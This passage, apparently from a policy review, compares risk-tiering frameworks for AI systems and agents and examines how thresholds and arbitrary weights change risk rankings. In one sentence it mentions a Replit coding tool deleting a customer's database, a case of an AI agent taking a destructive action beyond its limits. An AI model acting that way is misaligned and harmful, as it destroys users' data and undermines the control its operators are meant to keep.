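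Even without weights, scoring still requires judgement. The framework describes commerce agents as executing purchases and payments, and its scale gives a 3 for full authority to execute transactions. Yet its own example gives these agents a 1 on that dimension, the score for systems that only read or advise. That score is debatable, and a 3 would have moved the agents from medium to high risk, so two companies scoring similar agents could easily disagree by a whole tier.

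*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) also takes the highest result, but uses it to decide who may have access to a system. It assesses the system's capability, its autonomy, the consequences of errors in its field, and its declared use and safety record. A declared purpose can raise the tier but cannot lower it, so a developer cannot get a lower tier by calling a powerful model an educational tool. This closes the easiest loophole in grading by use. The drawback is that a school and a weapons laboratory would face the same tier for the same model.

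Khoo and colleagues, two of whom work for the Singapore government's technology agency, leave the cut-offs to each organisation. Their framework, ARC, is unrelated to TrustX's framework of the same name. It starts from what an agent can do by itself with its tools, such as running code or making payments, which is closer to agency than to the capability that model tests measure. The framework lists possible failures for each ability, and the organisation rates the impact and likelihood of each failure from 1 to 5. In one invented example, a research agent has 38 possible risks, of which 10 are serious enough to need safeguards, and a coding agent has 48, of which 25 need them.

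That difference comes partly from the agents and partly from the cut-offs. The company with the research agent acts on risks with a likelihood of 4 or more, while the company with the coding agent acts on risks with a likelihood of 3 or more. Letting each organisation choose its own cut-off suits internal management, because organisations differ in how much risk they can bear, but it would suit a law badly, because the people harmed by an agent do not get to choose the cut-off.

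### What arbitrary weights cost

Suppose regulators give the benefit scorer 5 out of 5 for the stakes of its use and 1 each for capability and agency. They give the coding agent 2, 4 and 5. If the three scores count equally, the agent ranks higher, with 11 points to 7. If use counts for more than about 54% of the total and the other two share the rest equally, the benefit scorer ranks higher, even though none of the individual scores have changed.

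Choosing the weights therefore involves the same disagreement about catastrophe as choosing a main variable, but the disagreement is harder to see. Critics can object that a rule that starts with use neglects rare disasters, whereas a weight of 0.6 looks like a technical finding even though someone chose it. Companies also have a reason to lobby over the weights, because a small change can move a whole class of products into a lower tier. The EU's criteria for designating models with systemic risk combine capability, tools and user numbers without any weights, which makes the use of judgement more obvious but the outcome harder to predict.

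Good evidence could justify a set of weights, but these scoring schemes have little of it. *Recursive Governance* relies on a simulation and TrustX on typical profiles. Khoo and colleagues come closest to real harms, because they support each risk on their draft list with an actual case or a published study. In one case, a Replit coding tool deleted a customer's database. This shows that the failure can happen, but not that agents with higher scores cause more harm. Khoo and colleagues leave that test to future work. Zheng and colleagues applied their framework to an agent in use at their company, which is evidence that reviewers can use the framework.

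A better test is possible with existing records. Researchers could collect pre-launch descriptions of government and company systems, including some that later caused serious harm and some that did not. Several assessors who didn't know the outcomes would score each system under each scheme, which would also show how often assessors agree. The sample needs systems that did not cause serious harm because a scheme that put everything in the top tier would catch Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch risk model without distinguishing them from safer systems. A combined scheme would justify its extra complexity if it separated the two groups better than a simple question about use. The records could not test how well it handled catastrophes that have never occurred.
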